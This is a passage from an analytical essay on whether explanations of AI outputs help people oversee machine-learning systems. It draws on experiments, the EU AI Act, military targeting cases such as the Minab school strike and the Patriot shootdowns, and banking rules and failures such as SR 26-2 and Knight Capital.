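The favourable evidence comes mostly from tasks in which an explanation makes an answer easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a choice people make by weighing the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right.

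Suppose a model is wrong in one case out of 50 and a loan officer needs two minutes to check each case. Finding one error then takes 100 minutes on average. If an explanation cuts each check to 12 seconds, finding one error takes ten minutes. But if the explanation takes two minutes to read, it saves no time. Finding an error also takes longer as models improve, because an officer has to check about 500 cases to find an error that occurs once in 500.

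Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes in which a simulated AI suggested the right exit. For some of the 340 people in the main study, the screen also highlighted the AI's path. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. The highlighted path did not reduce overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which take much longer to solve, it reduced overreliance and people's accuracy rose.

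Further experiments varied the effort of checking and the reward for correct answers. When the explanation was a written list of moves ("left, left, up"), overreliance was higher than with a highlighted path and no lower than with no explanation. When the researchers paid more for correct answers, overreliance fell. These results are good evidence that people check more when checking is easier or better rewarded. But the mazes were artificial, and every wrong explanation contained a visible mistake, which is rare in explanations of a credit score.

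*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the stronger claim that explanations help people decide well only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. It compares this with hard mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Its table lists 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where explanations allowed verification, such as mazes and trivia questions, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 others, including lending, fraud detection and sepsis treatment, they did not. In the remaining three, they did better than either alone with or without explanations. These results fit the claim closely, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the studies were done.

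A later result fits the theory less well. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten law-school questions each, along with answers from an AI that got six right. People who saw only the answers agreed with 62.5 per cent of the right ones and corrected 27.5 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations written by a language model, these rates rose to 89.2 and 47.5 per cent. The fourth premise requires both rates to rise, but Fok and Weld had classed written reasons for such questions as not allowing verification. Perhaps the newer explanations set out the logic clearly enough for readers to check it against the question.

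The benefit did not extend to visual puzzles, where people with written explanations corrected only 16.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes. People who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5 per cent, though with 20 people in each group this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.055). The law-school result also comes from groups of 20, and the paper reports identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, which suggests a copying mistake. Even with the best explanations, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

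The verification theory is a problem for the argument for explanations. Fok and Weld consider it largely irrelevant to these decisions whether an explanation is faithful to the model. A valid path through a maze proves that the exit is right, and a passage from a trusted source proves the answer to a trivia question, however the AI reached them. Evidence about the answer helps the operator, but the third premise is about true accounts of the model. The successful experiments are therefore a good reason to give a doctor the laboratory result behind a recommendation, but a much weaker reason to provide a list of feature attributions. They also leave open whether accounts of the model help a monitor, since Fok and Weld limit their claim to people deciding single cases.

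A loan officer can check that an applicant's stated income is correct, but no explanation available today can prove that the applicant will repay.

### Making people decide first

Designers can also make checking harder to skip. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept an answer, such as a delay before it appears or a requirement to give their own answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such steps reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did. The steps mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, and people tended to do better with designs they liked and trusted less. A hospital that chose software based on doctors' preferences might therefore end up with the version that let more errors through.

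Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the forcing steps also made people reject more of the AI's right answers. A bank might accept that drawback for large loans but not for every credit card application.

Committing to a first judgement does not by itself make a later explanation useful. In the three-stage puzzle experiment, everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the explanation still added nothing to accuracy. The benefit of judging first may come from having a separate opinion. *Beyond AI advice* reports that combining the independent judgements of people and AI is more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. A disagreement between two independent readings of an X-ray is a warning that needs no explanation of the model, but the hospital has to pay for a full human reading each time.

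### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

European law relies heavily on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, summarises it, overseers must be able to

- understand the system's capacities and limits;
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine;
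- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or override the output;
- stop the system.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority.

These duties do not apply yet. According to Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so it covers the underwriting model. For AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

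The duty to make overriding possible is the easiest to meet, since a designer can add a button. The duties to interpret the output and stay alert depend on the overseer's understanding and attention, and the experiments give little reason to think that an on-screen explanation ensures either. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help. A regulator can check that a bank has appointed and trained an overseer, but can't tell from those records whether the overseer would notice a mistaken refusal.

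### Nominal and effective oversight

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase "human in the loop" often makes a system look safe when nobody has examined what the human does. They point out that some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company has a reason to add a person in name only. They also cite a 2022 article in which Ben Green warned that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape blame for the harm.

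Wilson and colleagues' critique is persuasive against claims of safety made without evidence, but one of its arguments goes too far. They infer from the 2024 meta-analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes, because adding a person to a stronger AI reduced performance. That reduction was relative to the AI alone. Compared with people working alone, the combination gained most when the AI was the stronger of the two (g = 0.74).

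In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and they describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person also has to recognise bad outputs and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires the person to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone, well enough that the person and system together outperform either alone. They say explanations may be a prerequisite for some of this, but that overseers also need time, clear responsibilities and the power to intervene.

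The framework divides oversight into several layers. For a tool that checks brain scans for bleeding, for example, a radiologist reviews each flagged scan, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and a safety officer monitors for drift. This is a sensible response to the experiments because it doesn't rely on one hurried reader noticing a strange heat map. But the framework is a design and a documentation template, and nobody has yet shown that adopting it reduces harm in hospitals or banks.

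An institution can test whether explanations help its own staff catch errors by planting some. A bank could mix 50 recommendations known to be wrong into its loan officers' ordinary work, using software to stop any of them from taking effect. If the officers reject 20, they are catching about 40 per cent of such errors, with a margin of roughly 14 points either way. To test whether explanations raise that to 60 per cent, the bank would need about 95 planted errors with explanations and 95 without. It should also count the good recommendations that officers wrongly reject in each group. The result would apply only to the kinds of error the bank knew how to plant.

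## Military systems

Armed forces use machine learning in weapons that pick their own targets and in software that only recommends targets to people. People using the software therefore have at least some chance to read an explanation before an attack, which operators of an autonomous weapon may not have.

One prominent targeting system is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir makes for the US military. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. It also uses Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by strategic importance and draft a legal justification for each strike.

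### Enemies, rare trials and secrecy

The premise that testing cannot rule out serious failure is easy to defend in war. There is good reason to expect systems to perform worse in the field than in the laboratory, because enemies hide. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, say that performance necessarily falls because no dataset covers everything that can happen. That is too strong, since a real mission can be easier than the test. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, according to Defense Department data, so any claim that it is safe must depend on the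 people who check its output.

Real trials are also scarce. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the US and Israel struck 13,000 targets in the first month of their war on Iran, an exceptionally intense campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Even if none of those strikes had hit a protected site by mistake, the 3/n bound would show only that such mistakes happen less than once in about 4,300 strikes. The strikes were not independent trials either, because one neglected database can cause the same kind of error in hundreds of them.

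Secrecy makes the evidence harder to check because researchers outside the armed forces rarely see weapons test results, and an analyst in one office may not have access to another office's data.

### Monitoring before, during and after an attack

Monitoring starts before a weapon enters service, with a review by lawyers and engineers. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This review assesses the weapon in general, so it cannot account for what is in a particular building on the day of an attack.

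During an operation, a display typically shows the operator what the system has detected, how the model classifies it and how confident the model is. Software can also enforce limits on area, mission length and target type, even when nobody is watching. But these limits rely on the same labels as the rest of the system, so a rule against striking schools does not protect a school that the database lists as a barracks.

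Commanders often count on a person at the display to catch whatever the limits miss. Kroll and Berzins object that people who supervise automated systems are often ineffective, because they lose track of which mode the system is in, tire of alarms, come to depend on the machine and lose skills they no longer practise. They add that work on explainable AI can help, but is often too narrowly focused on the model and neglects wider reasons for trust or distrust, such as whether the model's data are out of date.

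After an attack, staff can compare the system's logs with new images and reports from the ground. In war, this monitoring of outcomes is slow and incomplete. An image of a destroyed building doesn't show who was inside, and if nobody attacks a target, there may never be an outcome to check. The second premise holds because staff learn the outcome only after people have died, though a review can still protect people near the next target. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whoever or whatever made the decision.

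### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two accidents with the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, show that an explanation may do little to help an operator in a hurry. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

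The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they had to cover many models worldwide. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats, with little on false alarms, and their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reported that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, and that friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one. At that ratio, software that caught every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile would be wrong in half its alarms.

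The Patriot applied written criteria, so engineers could say exactly why it had classified the Tornado as a missile. If the crew had been shown an explanation, they might have read that the object was descending fast towards the radar. This would have been true, and it would have encouraged them to fire. A second source of information about the aircraft would have helped them more, as would knowing beforehand that the criteria were broad and false alarms likely.

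### DARPA's explainable-AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a four-year programme on explainable AI in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the work of eleven teams that built systems that produce explanations and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. The teams worked on two military problems. In the first, an intelligence analyst has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue when many are false alarms. In the second, an operator has to decide which future missions to hand to an autonomous system. DARPA wanted explanations to cover a system's reasons, its strengths and weaknesses, and its likely behaviour in new situations.

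The programme measured people's satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust separately, and it planned to compare full explanations with partial ones and with none. A study from MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that many methods described as explainable have never been tested with the people who are supposed to understand them.

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's studies. Turek, the programme's last manager, reports in a 2021 presentation, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, that users preferred systems with explanations, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them. The effort of reading an explanation could also make people perform worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, which is the most encouraging finding for the fourth premise. However, Turek gives no figures for this effect, and it is hard to reconcile with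 the JAMA trial, in which heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model.

Training may account for some of the difference. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes one team's final study, in which experienced players defended a base in the video game StarCraft II. Each player could command two groups of soldiers or hand one group to an AI. The researchers had sabotaged the AI so that it failed in about a third of the attacks, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the number of soldiers was odd. Players first worked alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its past games.

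After receiving explanations, players understood the AI better and scored higher. They learned when to switch it off, and some moved their own soldiers to lure enemies out of the corner where the AI would fail. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. This is good evidence that explanations can help operators work around a model's faults. But the players had a tutorial, about an hour with the explanations, and instructions to read the explanations aloud. The researchers had also planted faults that followed simple rules, which gave the explanations something definite to describe.

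Even then, some players kept wrong beliefs about the AI. A few dismissed it as terrible after several failures, and others said it was scared of big enemies. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no person would fail that way. A soldier who expects a weapon to make human mistakes could also reject a correct explanation of its failures.

In the team's earlier work, an AI that played the arcade game Amidar seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, but the explanation software could not find any consistent reason for its moves. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the fault was in the AI. When they removed the enemies, moved the player, or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions. The failure to find an explanation led developers to a fault that the ordinary score had hidden.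 This supports the third premise, but only for developers who have time to experiment.

DARPA's programme ended in 2021 without finding a form of explanation that suited every user. Its software has since been used mainly by testers. Kitware, one of the contractors, reports in *CDAO JATIC* that a toolkit from the programme became part of a Pentagon project that supplies software for testing AI, where it is used on image models.

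### What US, British and NATO rules require

The 2023 text of DoD Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, requires displays that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. It also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can inspect, audit and explain, so an account of the model alone is not enough. The Pentagon's separate 2020 principle of traceability calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its data sources. Kroll and Berzins read this principle as a reason to review the decisions of the people and organisations that built a system as well as the system's outputs.

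Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It implements ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. The principles NATO adopted in 2021 also call for AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methods and sources.

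All these rules depend on the word "appropriate", and none specifies how many errors a person with an appropriate understanding should catch. They are easier to apply to documents than to people, because an auditor can check whether a data source has a recorded owner and date but has no comparable way to check whether an operator will notice a mistake in the minute before firing. The US directive may also not apply when staff assemble a list of targets, because it governs weapons, and Maven is planning software whose recommendations people approve.

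### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day of the Iran war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, about 120 of them children. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who described a series of smaller failures.

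1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, new walls and entrances separated it from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a soccer pitch.
2. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
3. The database still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff fed that entry into Maven with many others, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.
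4. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts. With Maven, much of that work took minutes, and some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence.
5. Nobody from the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which ran the operation, reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut the team from ten people to one and left it out of the planning.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Former military officials made a similar point in March, when they blamed people for the stale data in Maven. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack the school, and Admiral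 Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that people kept the final authority. These accounts are compatible with the officials' finding of overreliance, because users can trust software to do a job that it doesn't do even when it works as its makers intended.

These details come from anonymous officials and could change. The officials said in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but according to O'Connor the Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying CNN, reported that a separate review of the intelligence had been delayed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and said that the US had failed to do everything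 feasible to verify the target.

US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds across the whole force. This average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, since planners had worked on the list before the war and many people could work at once. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, 1,000 targets need 500 hours of work, which fifty reviewers could finish in ten hours. Central Command's original civilian-harm team of ten would need just over six working days, and its one remaining member would need about three months. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators get exceedingly little time to review targets.

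### What could have exposed the outdated intelligence

If Maven had produced a faithful explanation for recommending the site, the reasons might have been that the database listed a Revolutionary Guard facility there, the Guard's navy was a high priority, and a known base was next door. A reviewer would have found each reason sensible. The asthma rule in the pneumonia model stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew, whereas these reasons would have fitted what the staff already believed. A legal justification drafted by a language model could have made matters worse by turning the same false database entry into a fluent argument for the strike.

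The source and date of the entry would have been more useful. A reviewer who saw that the classification was many years old, and that nobody had compared it with recent images, would have had a reason to look at them. Software could also make this comparison automatically and hold back any target whose site has visibly changed since it was last classified, and neither measure requires explaining a model.

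Dates have weaknesses too. Someone may renew an entry without looking at the site, which makes old information look current. If 600 of 1,000 targets carried a warning about old data, hurried staff would probably start to ignore the warnings. The analyst's 2019 note was in another system, so the date on the main entry would not have led anyone to it, but connecting the two systems would have.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but if staff don't know how many errors it misses, they could come to rely on it as they had earlier relied on a check that did not exist.

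A general explanation of Maven might still have helped. Some staff believed that it would detect stale intelligence, and with an accurate description of what it did and did not check, they would have known that they had to do this themselves. DARPA had this sort of explanation in mind when it asked for an account of a system's weaknesses. Staff could have received it in training weeks before the war, when they had time to take it in.

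### Wood, UNIDIR and the Red Cross

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood (2024) similarly distinguishes preparation from combat. He argues that explanations mostly help the engineers who design a system or find out why it went wrong. Many autonomous weapons in service, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, follow simple rules, and soldiers need to know only the conditions in which the weapons work. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission, and a list made beforehand of everything that might influence the weapon would be too long to use or incomplete.

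When a person does supervise the weapon, Wood argues that a short explanation may omit the factor that matters, while a full one takes too long to read in combat. Commanders might also treat explainability as a formality, then give the system to people with little experience of it. Wood would rather pair each opaque system with a dedicated handler, as militaries do with combat dogs. A handler cannot read the dog's mind but learns from long experience when it will misbehave.

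The argument about time fits the Patriot cases well. The comparison with dogs is less convincing, because a retrained model can change overnight and a dog does not. A handler's familiarity also comes from situations that have already occurred, and an enemy will look for new ones. In the StarCraft study, playing alongside the AI did not significantly improve people's understanding of it, while explanations did. Wood could fairly reply that an hour or two of play is not comparable to a handler's experience, and that the explanations came between games, when Wood agrees they can be useful.

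Wood also discusses a 2020 report by Arthur Holland Michel for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. Michel argues that even a reliable autonomous system is unpredictable in one sense, because its users cannot foresee the situations it will meet. For example, nobody can say beforehand which way a drone will turn when it maps unknown tunnels. Wood answers that the same is true of a soldier, and that users need to predict only what a system will do in a given situation. This standard is reasonable, but it is hard to show that a machine-learning model meets it, because testing cannot cover every situation.

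The International Committee of the Red Cross is stricter than Wood, for whom a missing explanation may not matter if trained soldiers can predict what the weapon will do. In its 2021 position, it calls on states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, including any whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on what they may target and on where and for how long they may operate.

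### The case for not fielding

When neither testing nor explanations make a weapon safe enough, a commander can decline to use it. This option is easy to overlook because the argument for explanations starts from systems already in use.

The main objection is that an enemy may not show the same restraint. Kroll and Berzins cite the US National Security Commission on AI, which argued that the military must adopt AI for the country to keep its advantage. They reply that fragile AI could erode that advantage. The Iran war partly supports this reply. Feldstein says that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July, with the war still unresolved, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

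Such disasters also happen without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In 2021 a misidentification led to a US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

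The case for not fielding these systems is therefore strongest where speed has little proven value and a mistake would kill many civilians, as with strikes on a long list of fixed buildings. It is weakest for a ship's defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person's approval may mean losing the ship. Between these extremes, a force could keep the software but limit the number of strikes to what its reviewers can properly check. Five reviewers, for example, could check about 100 targets in ten hours.

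## Banks, lending and trading

Banks use machine learning in decisions that go wrong at very different speeds. A credit model's mistakes take months to appear, so a bank has time to study an explanation, but it may have lent to thousands of people before it discovers a problem. A trading algorithm can ruin its owner within an hour, and only other software can stop it in time. Banks are also starting to use language-model agents that can make payments or change customers' accounts. The time available for a person to intervene depends mostly on how the bank has set up the agent.

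### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, three US regulators replaced SR 11-7, the guidance on managing models that banks had followed since 2011. The new guidance, SR 26-2, appears in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The other two regulators are the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Under SR 26-2, checking a model has three main parts:

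- **conceptual soundness**, which asks whether the model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose;
- **outcomes analysis**, which compares the model's outputs with what actually happened;
- **ongoing monitoring**, which asks whether the model still works as products, customers and markets change.

Explanations come under the assessment of a model's conceptual soundness. Validators can sometimes examine the theory behind a model, but a machine-learning model may not have one. For such cases the regulators suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore use benchmarking without producing any explanation.

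The OCC used to ask banks for more. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe its 2021 handbook, a bank whose model was hard to evaluate had to determine whether the model was explainable enough for its use. The OCC withdrew the handbook's booklet on models and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models in *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced SR 26-2.

SR 26-2 also lets a bank use a model before validating it if the need is urgent, provided that the bank pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers tighter controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. This is sensible because if a recession begins and the current model keeps approving loans for people who are about to lose their jobs, a partly tested replacement with a cap on loan size may be safer.

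The guidance in SR 26-2 is not enforceable. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, agreed that the old framework did not fit language models, but objected that the regulators had removed it without a replacement. It said examiners would still ask banks how they tested and monitored such systems.

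### One credit model from approval to restriction

Suppose a bank makes 2,000 personal loans a month and wants to replace its points system with a model that combines hundreds of decision trees. The figures are invented.

The bank's validators, who did not build the model, test it on loans made after the training data end and find that it ranks borrowers better than the points system does. To judge whether the model is sound, they compute Shapley shares for 10,000 past applicants and plot how the predicted risk changes with each input. The model rates applicants with several recent credit enquiries as much riskier than those with none, which makes sense because people in financial trouble often apply to many lenders. The validators record this dependence on enquiries and approve the model only for loans up to £15,000, because the data contain few larger ones.

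Full results take a year, so each month the monitoring team looks for early signs of trouble by counting the borrowers who are at least 30 days late by the end of their third month. The model implies that 2 per cent of borrowers, or 40 out of 2,000, will be this late. Chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 6, so the team sets its alarm at 59, roughly three standard deviations above 40. January's loans produce 43 late borrowers, February's produce 38, and March's produce 66, which is above the alarm level.

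The team learns this at the start of July. It sorts the late borrowers by how they came to the bank and finds that 300 of March's loans went to people from a price-comparison website the bank had just begun working with. Of these borrowers, 24 (8 per cent) were late. The other 1,700 loans produced 42 late borrowers, not far above the 34 that the model implied.

The team now uses explanations to look for a cause. For the website's applicants, the Shapley shares show that having no enquiries lowered the predicted risk more than any other input did. Someone on the team knows that the website uses "soft" searches, which other lenders cannot see, so a person who has asked ten lenders for a quote looks like someone who has asked none. The team reruns the model on the 300 files, replacing zero enquiries with the average number. The predicted share of late borrowers rises from 2 to 5 per cent, which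 would account for half of the excess, but the team cannot explain the other half.

The bank's risk committee sends applicants from the website to loan officers, caps their loans at £5,000, and keeps using the model for everyone else. The bank could instead add a fixed amount to these applicants' predicted risk, which bankers call an overlay, but nobody knows how large it should be while half of the excess has no explanation. Whoever proposes these restrictions needs enough authority to overrule the sales department. SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts who have the standing to get a model changed.

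By July the bank has made about 900 more loans through the website. Checking the inputs would probably not have raised an alarm sooner. If 40 per cent of earlier applicants had no enquiries, the population stability index for that input would have reached only about 0.03. The count of late borrowers also leaves out anyone the model wrongly refused.

The bank had its best chance to avoid the losses before March, when it agreed to work with the website. The validators' notes recorded that the model relied on enquiries. Someone who had read them and knew how comparison websites search could have predicted the problem before the bank made a single loan. SR 26-2 recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use, which is a good time to reread an explanation. In this example, a general explanation of the model would have been more useful than 300 explanations of single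 decisions, but only to a reader who also knew something about the new customers.

### Reasons for refused applicants

In the United States, applicants who are refused credit have a legal right to an explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant about a refusal, which the law calls an adverse action. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. According to the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors that the lender actually considered, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. These requirements apply whether the lender uses a points system or a neural network.

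The commentary allows a lender to choose the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants. The two comparisons can give different reasons.

| | Income | Payment history |
|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 20 | 30 |
| Average of those who just passed | 28 | 33 |
| Average of all applicants | 30 | 45 |

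Compared with people who just passed, a rejected applicant falls short by 8 points on income and 3 on payment history, so income is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 10 and 15, so payment history is the main reason. Both answers are correct, but the letter to the applicant gives only one. The first comparison is more useful to someone hoping to qualify next year.

The letters also provide some monitoring, because they reach refused applicants, whose outcomes the bank never sees. An applicant who is told that a missed payment was the main reason, but who has never missed one, can tell the bank that its data are wrong. A faulty rule is harder to detect this way. If a model exaggerates the risk of self-employment, a self-employed applicant will receive a true reason but cannot show that the model gives it too much weight. The bank could look for such faults by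 counting how often each reason appears. If one reason suddenly became more common, the bank would at least know which refusals to review by hand.

### FinRegLab's tests of explanation tools

Lenders that use complex models often take these reasons from post-hoc tools such as SHAP, so the accuracy of the letters depends on the tools. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation in Washington, and researchers from Stanford University tested such tools in a 2022 study of consumer lending. They applied open-source methods and tools from seven companies to credit models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. The study covered three tasks required of lenders: writing letters to refused applicants, checking for discrimination and managing model risk.

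The researchers tested whether each tool's explanations were faithful to the model by changing the inputs the tool had identified and seeing how the model's prediction responded. Some tools found inputs that drove the predictions, even in complex models. Others did worse, and no tool was best at every job. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better against discrimination than the traditional remedy of dropping a suspicious input.

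These results are more encouraging than the impossibility theorem described earlier, but they don't contradict it, because the theorem rules out a general guarantee and FinRegLab checked particular tools on particular models by rerunning the models. A bank can and should do the same before it relies on a tool, since the study gives no reason to trust a tool that nobody has checked on the bank's own model. The study supports the premise that explanations of a credit model can be accurate enough. It has less bearing on whether validators or loan officers catch more faults with explanations than without them.

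### Trading and the Knight Capital failure

In trading, people usually have no time to read explanations. The best-known example is the failure of Knight Capital, an American brokerage firm, on 1 August 2012. Ordinary software caused the failure, not machine learning, but the case shows how fast an automated system can lose money and what could have stopped the losses.

According to the 2013 order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician had installed new trading code on only seven of Knight's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old function. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it, so the switch still activated it on the eighth server. When the market opened, this server kept sending orders because it no longer registered that customers' orders had already been filled. In 45 minutes, while trying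 to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, the staff guessed that the new code was to blame and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began to run Power Peg as well.

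A correct explanation would have prevented that second mistake. But Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and even a good engineer needs a few minutes to understand a good explanation. A hard limit can stop trading before anyone has diagnosed the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to any software that could block orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

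A rule that the SEC adopted in 2010 requires US brokers to have automatic controls that reject orders beyond preset limits. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised for breaking it. European rules also require trading firms to have a "kill" function that cancels all their outstanding orders. These controls suit machine-learning models because a loss limit works the same way whether the loss comes from a forgotten server or a neural network's bad prediction. A firm that stops trading suddenly may be left holding shares it had planned to sell a second later, but it can estimate the cost of this in advance and set the limit accordingly.

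Explanations are more useful to a trading firm before it switches a model on and after it switches it off than while the model is running. They might also reveal a danger that no single firm's limits can contain. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England listed herding and volatility in critical markets among the risks of AI in finance. If 50 firms each have a limit of £20 million an hour, together they can sell £1 billion in an hour without any firm breaching its limit. A regulator who knew that most of their models responded to the same signal could expect them to sell together. To learn this, the regulator would need comparable explanations from many competing firms, which have good commercial reasons to keep their models secret.

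### The OCC's framework for agents

In November, the OCC addressed the systems that SR 26-2 had left out. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, mainly generative and agentic AI. Following an executive order, US federal agencies now use the term "super intelligence" for what they previously called artificial intelligence.

The framework creates no new requirements. Its main principle is that controls should become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows, however simple or sophisticated the technology. For example, the OCC says that a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

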